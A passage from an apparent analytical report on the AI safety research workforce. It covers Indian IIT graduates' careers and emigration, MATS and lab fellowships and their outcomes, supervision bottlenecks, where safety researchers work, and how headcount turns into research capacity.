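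Big tech companies mostly recruit IIT students for their Indian offices. Choudhury and colleagues learned from placement staff that Microsoft had hired for its Indian subsidiary since 1990, while multinationals barred their American offices from recruiting directly at the IITs. People who moved to the United States for work often did so later, by transferring within their company. Direct offers for jobs abroad are still rare. At IIT Kanpur, they made up 15 of the 1,202 offers reported in the first phase of 2025–26, and at IIT Bombay, the number fell from 78 to 65 in 2024–25.

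Most jobs in these Indian offices involve engineering, but Microsoft and Google also have research labs in Bengaluru that take recent graduates for a year or two before a PhD. These positions could suit future safety researchers well because they offer supervision and a chance to publish without a five-year commitment, but there are far fewer of them than software jobs.

### Who goes abroad

The best evidence on emigration comes from the 2010 examination results. A programmer found a way to collect them from the official website and published them with names, scores, and where and what each person was due to study. Choudhury and colleagues took the 2,470 highest scorers outside the categories reserved for disadvantaged groups and searched for them on LinkedIn, in alumni yearbooks and on other sites. They found career information for almost 90% and assumed that the rest had stayed in India.

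By 2018, eight years after the examination, 34% of the sample had moved abroad. The share rose steeply with rank.

| Examination rank | Share abroad by 2018 |
|---|---|
| Top 10 | 90% |
| Top 100 | 62% |
| Top 1,000 | 36% |

Academic Jobs reports a similar result from the education site Careers360, which found that 23 of the 31 people who came first between 1990 and 2020 now live abroad. That group and the top ten of 2010 are both tiny, but the pattern across 2,470 people is hard to dismiss.

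Most people who left India went to graduate school. About 25% of the sample left for a master's degree or PhD, and 9% left for work. Only 8.6%, or about 210 people, left for a PhD. Of those who left, 65% went to the United States. Some people may have moved abroad or returned to India after 2018, so the figures show where people were about four years after their bachelor's degree, not where they settled.

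Today's share could well be lower, because the class of 2010 graduated before Indian trading firms paid $200,000 and before the American restrictions of 2025 and 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with a more recent class.

### Whether the institute itself makes people leave

The original five IITs, in Kharagpur, Bombay, Madras, Kanpur and Delhi, have the strongest reputations. Their graduates might emigrate more often because the institutes help them to, or simply because they are more able. Choudhury and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing people with identical scores:

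> Chance of moving abroad = baseline for that score + effect of a top-five IIT + other differences

Everyone in the sample had scored high enough to get into some course at a top-five IIT, and 73% went to one. The rest mostly chose another IIT or a different engineering college, often to study a more popular subject. The comparison therefore measures the effect of attending a top-five IIT, not the effect of attending an IIT at all.

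Choudhury and colleagues found that attending a top-five IIT raised the chance of going abroad for a PhD by 5.3 percentage points, more than doubling the 4.2% rate among people who studied elsewhere. The effect on moving abroad for any reason was 4.2 points and only weakly significant, and there was no clear effect on going abroad for work or a master's degree. When they also accounted for degree subject, the PhD effect fell to 3.9 points but remained significant.

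Students who already hoped to do a PhD abroad may have been more likely to choose a famous institute, which would exaggerate its effect. Family circumstances could also matter, since someone caring for a parent might choose a nearby college and later stay in India. The PhD result held when Choudhury and colleagues excluded people who studied near home, but they couldn't rule out differences in ambition. Vox IITK's *Impact of IITs on migration*, a review in a student publication at IIT Kanpur, also criticises the study for ignoring caste and class. The objection is reasonable because two people with the same score can have very different amounts of money for applications and travel.

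A cleaner test of the IIT name's effect came in June 2012, when the engineering institute of Banaras Hindu University became an IIT but kept the same staff and curriculum. Students already there had enrolled without knowing whether they would graduate from an IIT. Choudhury and colleagues compared 1,956 people who graduated between 2005 and 2015. After allowing for a gradual upward trend, they found that the new name raised the share who went abroad for graduate school within five years by 5.4 percentage points, from a base of 14.1%.

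Since the teaching hadn't changed, foreign universities were probably responding to the name. But the rise appears only among 2014 and 2015 graduates, so something else that happened in those years could explain part of it. A comparison with two colleges that didn't become IITs also showed an effect, but the result was statistically very noisy.

Contacts may also help. Among 39 people who went to leading American computer science departments, each additional professor from a student's own IIT was associated with a 30% higher chance of choosing that department. Professors from other IITs made no difference. The sample is small, but it suggests that an IIT graduate who becomes a safety professor abroad could attract students from the same institute for years.

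Safety groups that recruit only from the top five would miss 27% of the people in this sample. Those people had equally high scores and were less likely to leave for a PhD, so some may be easier to recruit.

### Doing research in India

A graduate who wants to do research without leaving India usually needs a PhD place. IIT Madras had 1,998 full- and part-time doctoral students and 686 faculty members in 2023–24, according to NIRF. It awarded 314 PhDs that year across all subjects, or 0.46 per faculty member. That almost matches the median for American computing departments, so IIT Madras, at least, isn't short of doctoral students for its size. The number of them who work on machine learning is unknown.

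Pay is a serious obstacle. In 2023 the Indian government raised its standard doctoral stipend to 37,000 rupees a month for the first two years and 42,000 after that, before any housing allowance. The starting rate is about $4,800 a year, less than a tenth of the median pay for a new computer science graduate at IIT Guwahati. The Prime Minister's Research Fellowship, which is much more selective, has paid 70,000–80,000 rupees a month, still less than half of what the median BTech graduate earns.

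The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.1 billion) over five years, plans to support 500 PhD students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates in AI. According to Academic Jobs, the first payments went to 130 BTech and 40 MTech students, or about 1% of the planned total. An undergraduate can get up to 100,000 rupees for a project, which is less than the highest-paid quant intern earns in a day.

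The 500 doctoral awards are the most relevant to safety, because eligible topics include interpretability and reducing bias. They would support about 100 new students a year if spread over five years. If 5% of those students chose a topic that safety researchers would consider safety research, India would gain five safety PhD students a year, though some of them would have done a PhD anyway. The smaller awards could still help by giving students early research experience.

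The mission also subsidises computing power. It originally planned to provide 10,000 GPUs, and in 2025 the government said it had arranged access to about 38,000. That is more than the trading firm XTX Markets has, but researchers, start-ups and companies across the country share them. A PhD student who studies the internals of a small open model needs only a few GPUs, so computing power is probably a less common obstacle in India than pay or supervision.

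Private money also supports some research training. FP Launchpad, a centre that opened at IIT Madras in January 2026 with support from Jane Street, is taking eight recent graduates as its first fellows. They work full-time on programming languages and formal verification (proving mathematically that software does what its designers intended). Fellows can earn credits towards a degree, publish papers or go on to engineering jobs.

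The centre focuses on OCaml, the programming language that Jane Street uses, so the firm may gain better tools and future recruits. Formal verification could also help AI safety, for example by checking the software that confines a model during a test. But FP Launchpad isn't a safety programme, and it has only eight fellows, compared with QuadEye's 40 hires.

### Safety organisations in India

India's government safety body, the IndiaAI Safety Institute, isn't an obvious place for a graduate to apply. The government announced it in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners, whereas the UK AI Security Institute hires a large technical staff of its own. There appear to be no public figures for the Indian institute's staff or budget.

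The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras is one university group linked to the AI Safety Institute, and its website has a page for the institute (Centre for Responsible AI's *AISI (AI Safety Institute)*). Google gave $1 million towards setting up the centre. The centre studies fairness and the effects of systems already in use as well as the risks of advanced AI, so counting everyone there as a safety researcher would inflate the total.

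Two small groups have tried to bring Indians into the field more directly. Axiom Futures, which the nonprofit Impact Academy incubated, launched a two-month alignment fellowship in Bangalore in June 2024. It gave fellows a stipend, housing, a mentor from an established safety group and a week in London. One of its research managers is a 2022 computer science graduate of IIT Bombay who also works on alignment at FAR.AI, which shows that IIT graduates can get safety jobs.

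AI Safety India asks for much less commitment. Its first course, in June 2025, took 6–10 hours a week, required no background in safety and ended with a supervised project. People outside India could join.

Neither group seems to have published how many participants later found safety jobs. A two-month fellowship with a mentor is more likely to lead to a job than a part-time course, but it costs far more per person and can take fewer people.

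### How China differs

China trains many more top AI researchers than India and has more research jobs for them at home. In Ma and Yang's 2025 sample, 57% of NeurIPS authors had earned their first degree in China and 41% worked there, so at most 72% of the Chinese-educated authors had stayed or returned.

The share of India's top 1,000 scorers who were still in India in 2018 was also 64%, but most of them were presumably not publishing AI research, as every author in the Chinese figure was. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, train advanced models, so China's graduates can work on such models without emigrating. Indian graduates have far fewer such opportunities at home.

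Elite universities are important for emigration from both India and China. Choudhury and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Chinese students in American PhD programmes overwhelmingly came from a small set of selective universities. It isn't clear that keeping more researchers at home helps China produce safety researchers, since graduates who stay can just as easily spend their careers making models more capable.

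### Where potential safety researchers are lost

Emigration is a loss to India but often not to safety research. Most safety jobs are in the United States and Britain, so a graduate who moves there for a PhD probably becomes more likely to enter the field. The same is true of an employee who transfers to an office near a frontier lab and later changes employer.

The choice of first job almost certainly removes more people. At IIT Madras, 714 students finished four-year degrees on time in 2023–24. Of these, 549 took jobs through placement and 153 went on to further study, which could include a business degree. If about 5% of computing graduates join quant firms, ordinary jobs in software, engineering and consulting take more than ten times as many.

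It is much less certain how many of those people would have become safety researchers. Most may never have considered the field, and some would have considered it fairly and decided against it. Trading firms and foreign universities also take a disproportionate share of the highest scorers on the entrance examination. If safety research depends mainly on a few exceptional people, headcounts understate the loss to trading. But the examination may be a poor guide to who those people are, because it tests how well 18-year-olds solve problems with known answers.

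Persuading more graduates to apply would have a limited effect by itself. If 1% of 4,000 computing graduates applied to a fellowship as selective as MATS, two or three of those 40 would get in, displacing other applicants. Adding mentored places in India could help more, particularly if they paid enough to compete with an ordinary software job and opened before students accepted pre-placement offers.

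The IITs could find out how much talent is lost at this step, because they already record where graduates take their first jobs. If they also asked each year's graduates whether they had heard of safety research, applied for a post or turned one down, they would learn whether the main problem is awareness, the number of places or pay.

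## How fellowships and mentors turn graduates into safety researchers

Graduates who want to work on safety often have no experience in the field and know nobody in it. Fellowships try to fix both problems by paying for a few months of research mentored by an established safety researcher. MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, has taken 631 people since late 2021 and has published an unusual amount about how it selects them.

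### How MATS chooses its fellows

Each fellow joins a stream, which is one mentor or a small group of mentors with a shared research agenda. MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and narrowed them down in three stages (MATS, 2026).

Applicants to MATS first described their background and chose broad research areas. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models then scored the remaining applications against written criteria. In the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. The top 600 or so applicants could then apply to specific streams, whose mentors ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers, to one in five of the people the mentors considered and about 5% of everyone who applied. It put another 63 people on a waiting list.

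Research experience far from a stream's subject counted for 60% of its normal value. An astrophysicist who earned 80 out of 100 for research would get 48, lowering their overall score by 16 points. This reduction is reasonable for a project of a few months, but it works against people changing fields, even though MATS invites technical researchers with no machine learning experience.

The process for winter 2027 was similar. MATS gave applicants a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who advanced in the empirical track also took a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. Applicants also ranked the streams so that each successful applicant received one offer. MATS forbids applicants from using language models to write their answers, although it used such models to grade the summer round.

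Applications only weakly predict how well fellows will do. In three earlier cohorts, information from MATS applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, helped to predict who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. The test may still be useful, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. Those admitted despite poor coding scores probably had unusual strengths elsewhere, which would hide any benefit of coding skill.

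### Length, pay and computing budget

MATS used to run summer and winter cohorts, and in 2026 it added an autumn one as part of a move to three a year. The table compares the terms of recent MATS cohorts with those Anthropic advertised for cohorts starting in May and July 2026, and those OpenAI (2026) announced for a pilot running from September 2026 to February 2027.

| Fellowship | Main programme | Stipend per week | Computing budget |
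|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $1,250 | $12,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | About $1,150 | $8,000 a month |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $1,600 | $24,000, or more in technical streams |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 | About $15,000 a month |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026–27 | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend, amount not announced | API credits and other support |

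MATS also pays for travel, housing and weekday meals, so the gap between its stipend and Anthropic's is smaller than it looks. Both programs pay less than the roughly $5,000 a week that trading firms pay interns. The stipend may not matter much to participants. In a 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part unpaid, though the survey excluded anyone who had stayed away because of the money.

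About 75% of MATS fellows continue from the 12-week main programme into an extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS estimates that fellows spend around 60% of their total time in the extension. Someone who leaves a job for the fellowship may therefore spend most of a year on it before looking for a permanent post. Autumn fellows who continue receive $7,680 a month, according to MATS.

MATS opens applications for summer 2027 on 17 December 2026, months after trading firms began making internship offers for the same summer.

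Anthropic's fellows mostly work with open models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's fellows get no access to internal systems. A university group with a reasonable computing budget could run many of the same experiments, but it would usually lack a mentor who works at a lab and can recommend the fellow to colleagues there.

### Who has permission to take part

Anthropic's 2026 fellowship advertisement required fellows to have permission to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada, and to live in that country during the programme. Anthropic wouldn't sponsor visas for the fellowship, although it does for full-time staff. It could therefore sponsor a strong graduate in India for a job but not for the fellowship that might lead to one. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, an October 2026 advertisement for experts in subjects such as law and philosophy, also requires existing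 permission to work in the United States.

A foreign graduate of an American university could probably do the research on OPT, the work permission for recent graduates, if it relates to their degree. Four months of research would use up a third of the basic year. A graduate who then needed the two-year extension would have eight months left to find an employer that meets its requirements.

MATS is much more open to people from abroad, who it says make up roughly half of its fellows. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS provides J-1 exchange visitor visas to foreigners who take part full-time in Berkeley. It offers no visa support in London, but still suggests that office to people who have trouble getting an American visa. They would need some other permission to be in Britain, or could ask their mentor to supervise them remotely.

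A J-1 visa for the fellowship doesn't let someone take a permanent job afterwards. The next employer usually has to sponsor an H-1B or O-1. MATS therefore solves the visa problem only for the fellowship itself, and getting a visa for the next job is harder, except perhaps for fellows who join a nonprofit exempt from the H-1B cap.

OpenAI allows fellows to work remotely or from Berkeley, and leaves its eligibility rules to the application form.

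### What happens to fellows afterwards

When it opened applications for summer 2026, MATS reported that it had supported 446 fellows and that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. That share of all 446 fellows would be about 357 people, nearly a third of McAleese's 2025 estimate for the whole field. MATS and McAleese probably define the field differently, though, since MATS includes security work. By December 2026, MATS reported a share of 75% for alumni from before 2026. The drop could be due to rounding, a change in method, or alumni leaving the field.

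In an older but more detailed survey from 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes what they were doing, and 72 (46%) answered. Of these, 78% were doing alignment work, including 49% who were working or interning somewhere and 29% who were doing independent research. Independent research can be a good way to start, but it often depends on short grants. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found working from grant to grant too stressful. The 49% figure is therefore a better estimate than 78% of how many end up in lasting jobs, though it includes interns.

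Only three alumni who responded said they were working to make AI more capable, and two of them answered too late for the main results, so the published share is 1.4%. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of whom also worked on alignment. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

The survey's response rate makes its result very uncertain. About 157 people had finished the four programmes, and 85 of them didn't answer. Around 56 of those who did were doing alignment work. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't answer were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it. If those who didn't answer were half as likely to be doing alignment work as those who did, the overall share would be 57%.

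Even a perfect survey wouldn't show how many people MATS had turned into safety researchers, because it has no comparison group. MATS accepts about one applicant in twenty and favours people with relevant experience, many of whom might have found safety jobs without it. The waiting list could provide a rough comparison. Suppose that after three years 90 of the 120 people with offers (75%) worked in safety, and so did 50% of the 63 people on the waiting list. The fellowship would then have added about 30 researchers, since about 60 of the 120 would have worked in safety anyway. This estimate could be too high, because mentors ranked the fellows above the people on the waiting list, or too low if some of those people joined a later cohort, since MATS encourages them to reapply. MATS doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

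Some fellows also take jobs that other good candidates would have filled. Fellows who start new organisations are a partial exception, because they create jobs. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded safety start-ups. One of these is Apollo Research, whose chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, thinks it almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS.

In a 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Successful alumni were probably more likely to respond, but the answers suggest that much of the benefit comes from being recognised by employers. Better skills increase the amount of research the field can do, while a stronger CV may only change who gets hired. A stronger CV can still be useful if it helps an employer find a good candidate they would otherwise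 have missed.

Anthropic reports that more than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer and more than 80% produced papers. Response bias shouldn't affect the offer figure, since Anthropic knows whom it made offers to. But not everyone accepts an offer, and Anthropic might have hired some of these people without the fellowship.

### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the staff they needed. Many said that talented junior people were arriving faster than organisations could train them, because there were too few senior researchers to supervise them.

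A beginner needs someone to help choose a project, notice when an experiment is misleading, and say when to give up on an idea. A senior researcher can do this well for only a few people. So an organisation with the money for another post but no spare supervisor looks for someone who can already work alone, usually an experienced researcher. If it misjudges and the new employee needs more help than expected, everyone else gets less.

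This explains why employers care so much about references. The interviewees trusted having worked with a candidate themselves, or a strong recommendation from a researcher they knew, more than credentials, interviews or publications. They found ordinary academic references of little use because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A safety researcher who has supervised twenty fellows can say that a candidate was the second best of them, and would risk their own reputation by exaggerating.

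MATS's selection data suggest that employers could be relying too heavily on references. A reference from someone at a safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type of reference. But it was only modestly related to mentors' later ratings of the fellow, and most of that relationship disappeared once MATS accounted for the rest of the application. People with such references may already have had more experience. Either way, a capable graduate who has never met a safety researcher is at a disadvantage, and fellowships help most if they admit some of these graduates.

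Employers disagreed about how long they needed to assess someone. Some found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but leave little time for research.

Frontier labs are unusual because much of their safety work is engineering. Some staff test new ideas, while engineers build the ideas that work into the company's products. One of these engineers might have to make a model refuse more dangerous requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. People can't practise this outside a lab, and it takes software skills that usually come from years in industry. Labs therefore fill many of these posts with engineers they already employ, who know their systems.

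An engineer on a lab's product team may thus be closer to a safety implementation job than a MATS fellow with two papers. Training more fellows therefore won't do much to fill these jobs, though fellows with specialist knowledge, such as how to test language models, can still compete for the labs' research jobs. Fellowship statistics also don't include engineers who move into safety work from product teams.

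Governance employers instead complained that many technically strong candidates didn't know how laws and regulations get made, and that reading about it was a poor substitute for working in government. MATS interviewed fewer people about governance, so this finding is less certain.

The interviews are useful evidence about why employers reject people, but they don't measure how many posts lack a supervisor. MATS chose the organisations and summarised impressions. It also runs a fellowship and asks for donations, so it has an interest in concluding that fellowships are an important way into the field. Some large organisations did have people free to supervise, but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits.

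### Whether supervisors or applicants are scarcer

The case that supervision limits the field can be put as simple arithmetic:

> New posts for beginners each year = supervisors × beginners each can supervise ÷ years before a beginner can work alone

Sixty supervisors who can each take two beginners for two years have room for 60 new people a year, however many apply. If better training cuts the two years to 18 months, they have room for 80 a year.

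Fellowships need little of this time. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists some streams that offer only 30 to 60 minutes by default, while two or three hours isn't uncommon at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group. At one hour a week, 120 fellows use 1,440 hours of meetings over 12 weeks, which is less than one person's working year. Messages and comments on drafts add to that, but MATS's research managers do some of the supervision. Supervising an employee for two years takes far more time, so the shortage probably does more harm when fellows look for jobs than when they apply for fellowships.

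MATS could also find more mentors if it lowered its standards. It says it asked advisers to rate would-be mentors out of ten, and generally accepted those who scored at least 7 and some who scored between 5 and 7. But alumni got less from mentors who had little time or little mentoring experience, so adding weaker mentors would increase the number of fellows more than the amount of useful training.

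Some evidence suggests that many applicants aren't good enough, a problem that more supervisors wouldn't solve. MATS rejected almost three-quarters of the summer 2026 applicants before any mentor saw them, and of the 600 who remained, mentors almost never ranked those with the lowest scores. Extra applicants haven't obviously produced better fellows. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows completed applications rising from 878 for one cohort to 1,454 for the next, but mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. Mentors may compare fellows with each other rather than with a fixed standard, which would keep the average steady even if their ability changed. Still, MATS thinks its applicant pool limits the quality of its cohorts more than its selection process does.

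An acceptance rate of 5% doesn't show how much talent MATS turned away. The rate would be the same whether 1,000 of the 2,200 applicants could have done good work or only 120, but MATS would have wasted a great deal of talent in the first case and almost none in the second.

Applications are a weak guide to how well people would do, so MATS probably turns away some very good people. Suppose that applications explain 25% of the variation in performance (a correlation of 0.5), and that application quality and performance are both normally distributed. If MATS admitted the 5% with the best applications, it would get only about a quarter of the true top 5%. This probably overstates the loss, because the 25% comes from fellows who had already been selected, and their applications differ less than those in the whole pool. But a rejection from MATS is clearly weak evidence that someone couldn't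 do the work.

The waiting list is better evidence than the acceptance rate of how many more good fellows MATS could have taken. Mentors ranked the 63 people on it lower, which suggests that mentors would have been willing to supervise at least some of them if there had been room. Admitting them would have made the cohort up to 50% larger. The waiting list doesn't suggest that MATS could have found 500 more good fellows among the people it rejected.

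The autumn cohort, which finished on 4 December 2026, should provide a better test. If mentors rate its fellows as highly as earlier ones, MATS will have added a third cohort without running short of good applicants. If the ratings fall, the pool of applicants may already be limiting its growth. Weaker mentoring could also make fellows do worse, so it would be important to check that the autumn mentors were as experienced as the others.

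At the beginner level, supervision and jobs that include it seem scarcer than applicants, though the evidence is mostly from interviews. Applicants who can run their own projects are scarce, and they are also the people who could supervise others. Anthropic has started to look for them outside the field. In November 2026 it invited professors, technical founders and senior engineers to apply for a residency of six weeks to six months, paid at a rate of $350,000–$500,000 a year, with no background in machine learning required. A physicist who has run a laboratory already knows how to choose problems and manage junior researchers, but may need more than six months to learn which problems matter in AI safety. Anthropic expects residents to be ready for full-time AI research afterwards, but that research needn't be on safety.

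## How headcount becomes research capacity

A safety researcher's employer decides which models they can study, how much computing power they get and what they can publish. How much research 600 people can do therefore depends partly on where they work.

### Where safety researchers work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the technical staff of each organisation. The table groups them by type of employer and substitutes newer figures for two of the groups. One is a count of 373 safety staff at four labs, which Mentat attributes to Olson. The other is the technical staff of the AI Security Institute, which has grown to over 100 according to DSIT, the British government department responsible for the institute.

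| Employer | 2025 count | Share | With newer figures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 85 | 14% | 373 | 40% |
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 254 | 42% | 254 | 27% |
| Universities | 136 | 23% | 136 | 14% |
| Other companies | 78 | 13% | 78 | 8% |
| Government institutes | 51 | 8% | 101 | 11% |
| Total | 604 | 100% | 942 | 100% |

The labs' share could be anywhere between these two figures, so it isn't clear whether labs or nonprofits employ more technical safety researchers. The 40% figure is probably too high, because Olson may have counted safety staff more broadly. The newer column also leaves nonprofits and universities at their 2025 size, although some have grown quickly since.

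The nonprofit figure overstates how much research nonprofits do themselves. About 83 of the 254 people work for organisations such as MATS, Apart Research and Constellation, which mainly train, host or organise other researchers. But the list has only 20 people at MATS, so it apparently leaves out the fellows, who number about 120 in a single cohort.

Governance staff are spread very differently. Of the 489 people in the non-technical table, about 85 work for government bodies, 53 for universities and only 20 for labs. Nearly all the rest work for nonprofits and think tanks. The table omits Anthropic's policy staff, so the true number at labs must be higher.

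### What each employer gives and withholds

The table describes typical conditions, and individual employers differ.

| Employer | Unreleased models | Computing power | Freedom to publish | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Direct access | Most, but other teams compete for it | The lab can delay or refuse | None from the lab |
| Nonprofit | By agreement with a lab | What donors and free credits cover | High, except under access agreements | High, but may rely on a lab's goodwill |
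| Government institute | By agreement with a lab | What the public budget covers | Limited by security and access terms | From labs, not from government |
| University | Rare | Little | Very high | High, unless a lab funds the work |

METR's recent work at Anthropic illustrates the terms on which outsiders get access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

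In exchange for this access, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions affected them.

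METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An Anthropic employee could have reached the same conclusion, but would probably have needed permission to publish it. METR still has some reason to be tactful if it wants Anthropic to give it access again.

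Without such access, outsiders have little evidence to study. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that evidence on how far AI is automating AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If it does, a researcher who wants to study its newest models will have less reason to join the company.

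The UK AI Security Institute has access agreements with the major developers and has tested more than 30 advanced models. It can also supervise junior staff well because it has hired senior people. The institute says its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. But it has warned that low-budget tests may understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports. An institute with access to models and many testers but little computing power could therefore wrongly conclude that a model is harmless.

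Labs have tried to protect their safety goals through their governance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, that can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. This might protect a safety team's budget from impatient shareholders, but it doesn't make the team's findings independent, since the company still employs the team.

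### Safety staff and total staff

The number of technical safety researchers grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025. According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown much faster at the labs since 2022, by an average of 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. The safety field doubled in three years, and a group growing at OpenAI's rate would become more than seven times as large in the same period.

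OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). If it started with 4,500 employees, including the 200 safety staff in Olson's count, it would need about 355 safety staff to keep their share at 4.4%. With no additional safety staff, that share would fall to 2.5%.

Comparing safety teams with total staff is harsh, because many of OpenAI's new employees won't work on research. Safety may even be growing as a share of research at some labs. In early 2026, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, faster than the company's research and engineering staff as a whole, though small teams can triple more easily than large ones.

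### Why twice the staff may not do twice the research

Adding people can't overcome every limit on research. If METR had sent 25 people to Anthropic, they could have analysed the data faster, but they still couldn't have published what the company redacted. A university group can't test an unreleased model without access to it, however many students the group has.

Computing power usually limits research more gradually. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt developed for progress in AI software:

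> Progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Doubling both staff and computing power doubles progress, but doubling staff alone multiplies it by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, because each person has half as much computing power for experiments. By the same formula, 25% more staff would produce only 13% more research.

The model describes work that makes AI more capable, and nobody appears to have estimated the exponents for safety. They must differ a lot between areas of safety research. If the exponent on labour were 0.9 for mathematical theory, doubling the staff would produce 87% more research. If it were 0.3 for large-scale testing of models, doubling the staff would produce only 23% more, and a testing group might do better to spend its next grant on computing power.

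### A worked example

Suppose the technical field has 600 researchers and 10% of them leave in a year. To still grow by 25% that year, the field needs 210 entrants: 60 to replace those who left and 150 to bring the total to 750.

The 25% growth rate is close to past growth, but the 10% annual departure rate is a guess. A single employer can lose people much faster. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports, citing a former researcher, that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the safety of highly capable future AI had left by August 2024. Those who joined other safety teams didn't leave the field, so the field's overall departure rate should be lower. If 20% left each year, the field would need 270 entrants to grow by 25%.

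The number of entrants depends on how many people the field can train and how many suitable people it can hire. The number of training places follows from the number of supervisors, as in the earlier formula for beginners' posts. The other two quantities are:

> Available candidates = applicants × share strong enough × share who accept the pay × share who can get permission to work
>
> Entrants = training places or available candidates, whichever is smaller

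The next table shows two invented versions of the field, one with too few supervisors and one with too few strong applicants. Every number is either an assumption or calculated from assumptions.

| Assumption | Too few supervisors | Too few strong applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | 105 | 150 |
| Beginners per supervisor | 2 | 2 |
| Years of training | 1 | 1 |
| **Training places** | **210** | **300** |
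| Applicants | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Strong enough | 10% | 10% |
| Accept the pay | 80% | 80% |
| Can get permission to work | 75% | 75% |
| **Available candidates** | **300** | **210** |

Both versions produce 210 entrants. The table below increases one factor at a time by a fifth and leaves everything else the same.

| Change | Entrants with too few supervisors | Entrants with too few strong applicants |
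|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 210 |
| A fifth more applicants | 210 | 252 |
| Higher pay, which 96% accept | 210 | 252 |
| Easier visas, so that 90% can work | 210 | 252 |
| A fifth more supervisors | 252 | 210 |

With 252 entrants, the field would grow by 32% instead of 25%. More applicants, higher pay and easier visas all have the same effect in the model because it multiplies them. In practice they would cost very different amounts, and an advertising campaign might attract weaker applicants. If only 5% of the extra 700 applicants were strong enough, the number of entrants would rise to 231 instead of 252.

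Adding supervisors helps only until there are enough places for all the candidates. In the version of the field that starts with too few supervisors, this happens at 150 supervisors, who provide 300 places.

The example assumes that pay affects only whether candidates accept an offer, but higher pay could also persuade researchers to stay. If it cut the leaving rate from 10% to 5%, the field would end the year with 780 people in both versions, without any extra entrants. Keeping experienced researchers is especially valuable where supervision is scarce, because the field loses two training places with each supervisor who leaves. Similarly, a visa for someone who can supervise could add three people to the field, the supervisor and two trainees.

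The single year of training is probably the most optimistic assumption. If beginners needed two years, 105 supervisors could take on only 105 new people a year, and the field would grow by 7.5%. The real field seems closer to the first version for beginners and to the second for people who can run their own projects. A funder could therefore get more from recruiting a few experienced researchers than from attracting thousands of graduates.

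Headcount also rises sooner than output. Suppose all 600 original researchers were fully productive, each beginner does half as much work in the first year, and each of the 105 supervisors loses a fifth of their time. The field then does the work of 624 fully productive researchers (540 + 105 − 21), only 4% more than before, with 25% more people. Most of the benefit would come in later years, if the beginners stay.

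### How much research AI already does

These calculations assume that people do all the work, which is no longer true at the labs. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it covers AI research in general, so the share for safety research could be higher or lower.

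METR instead measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, it estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

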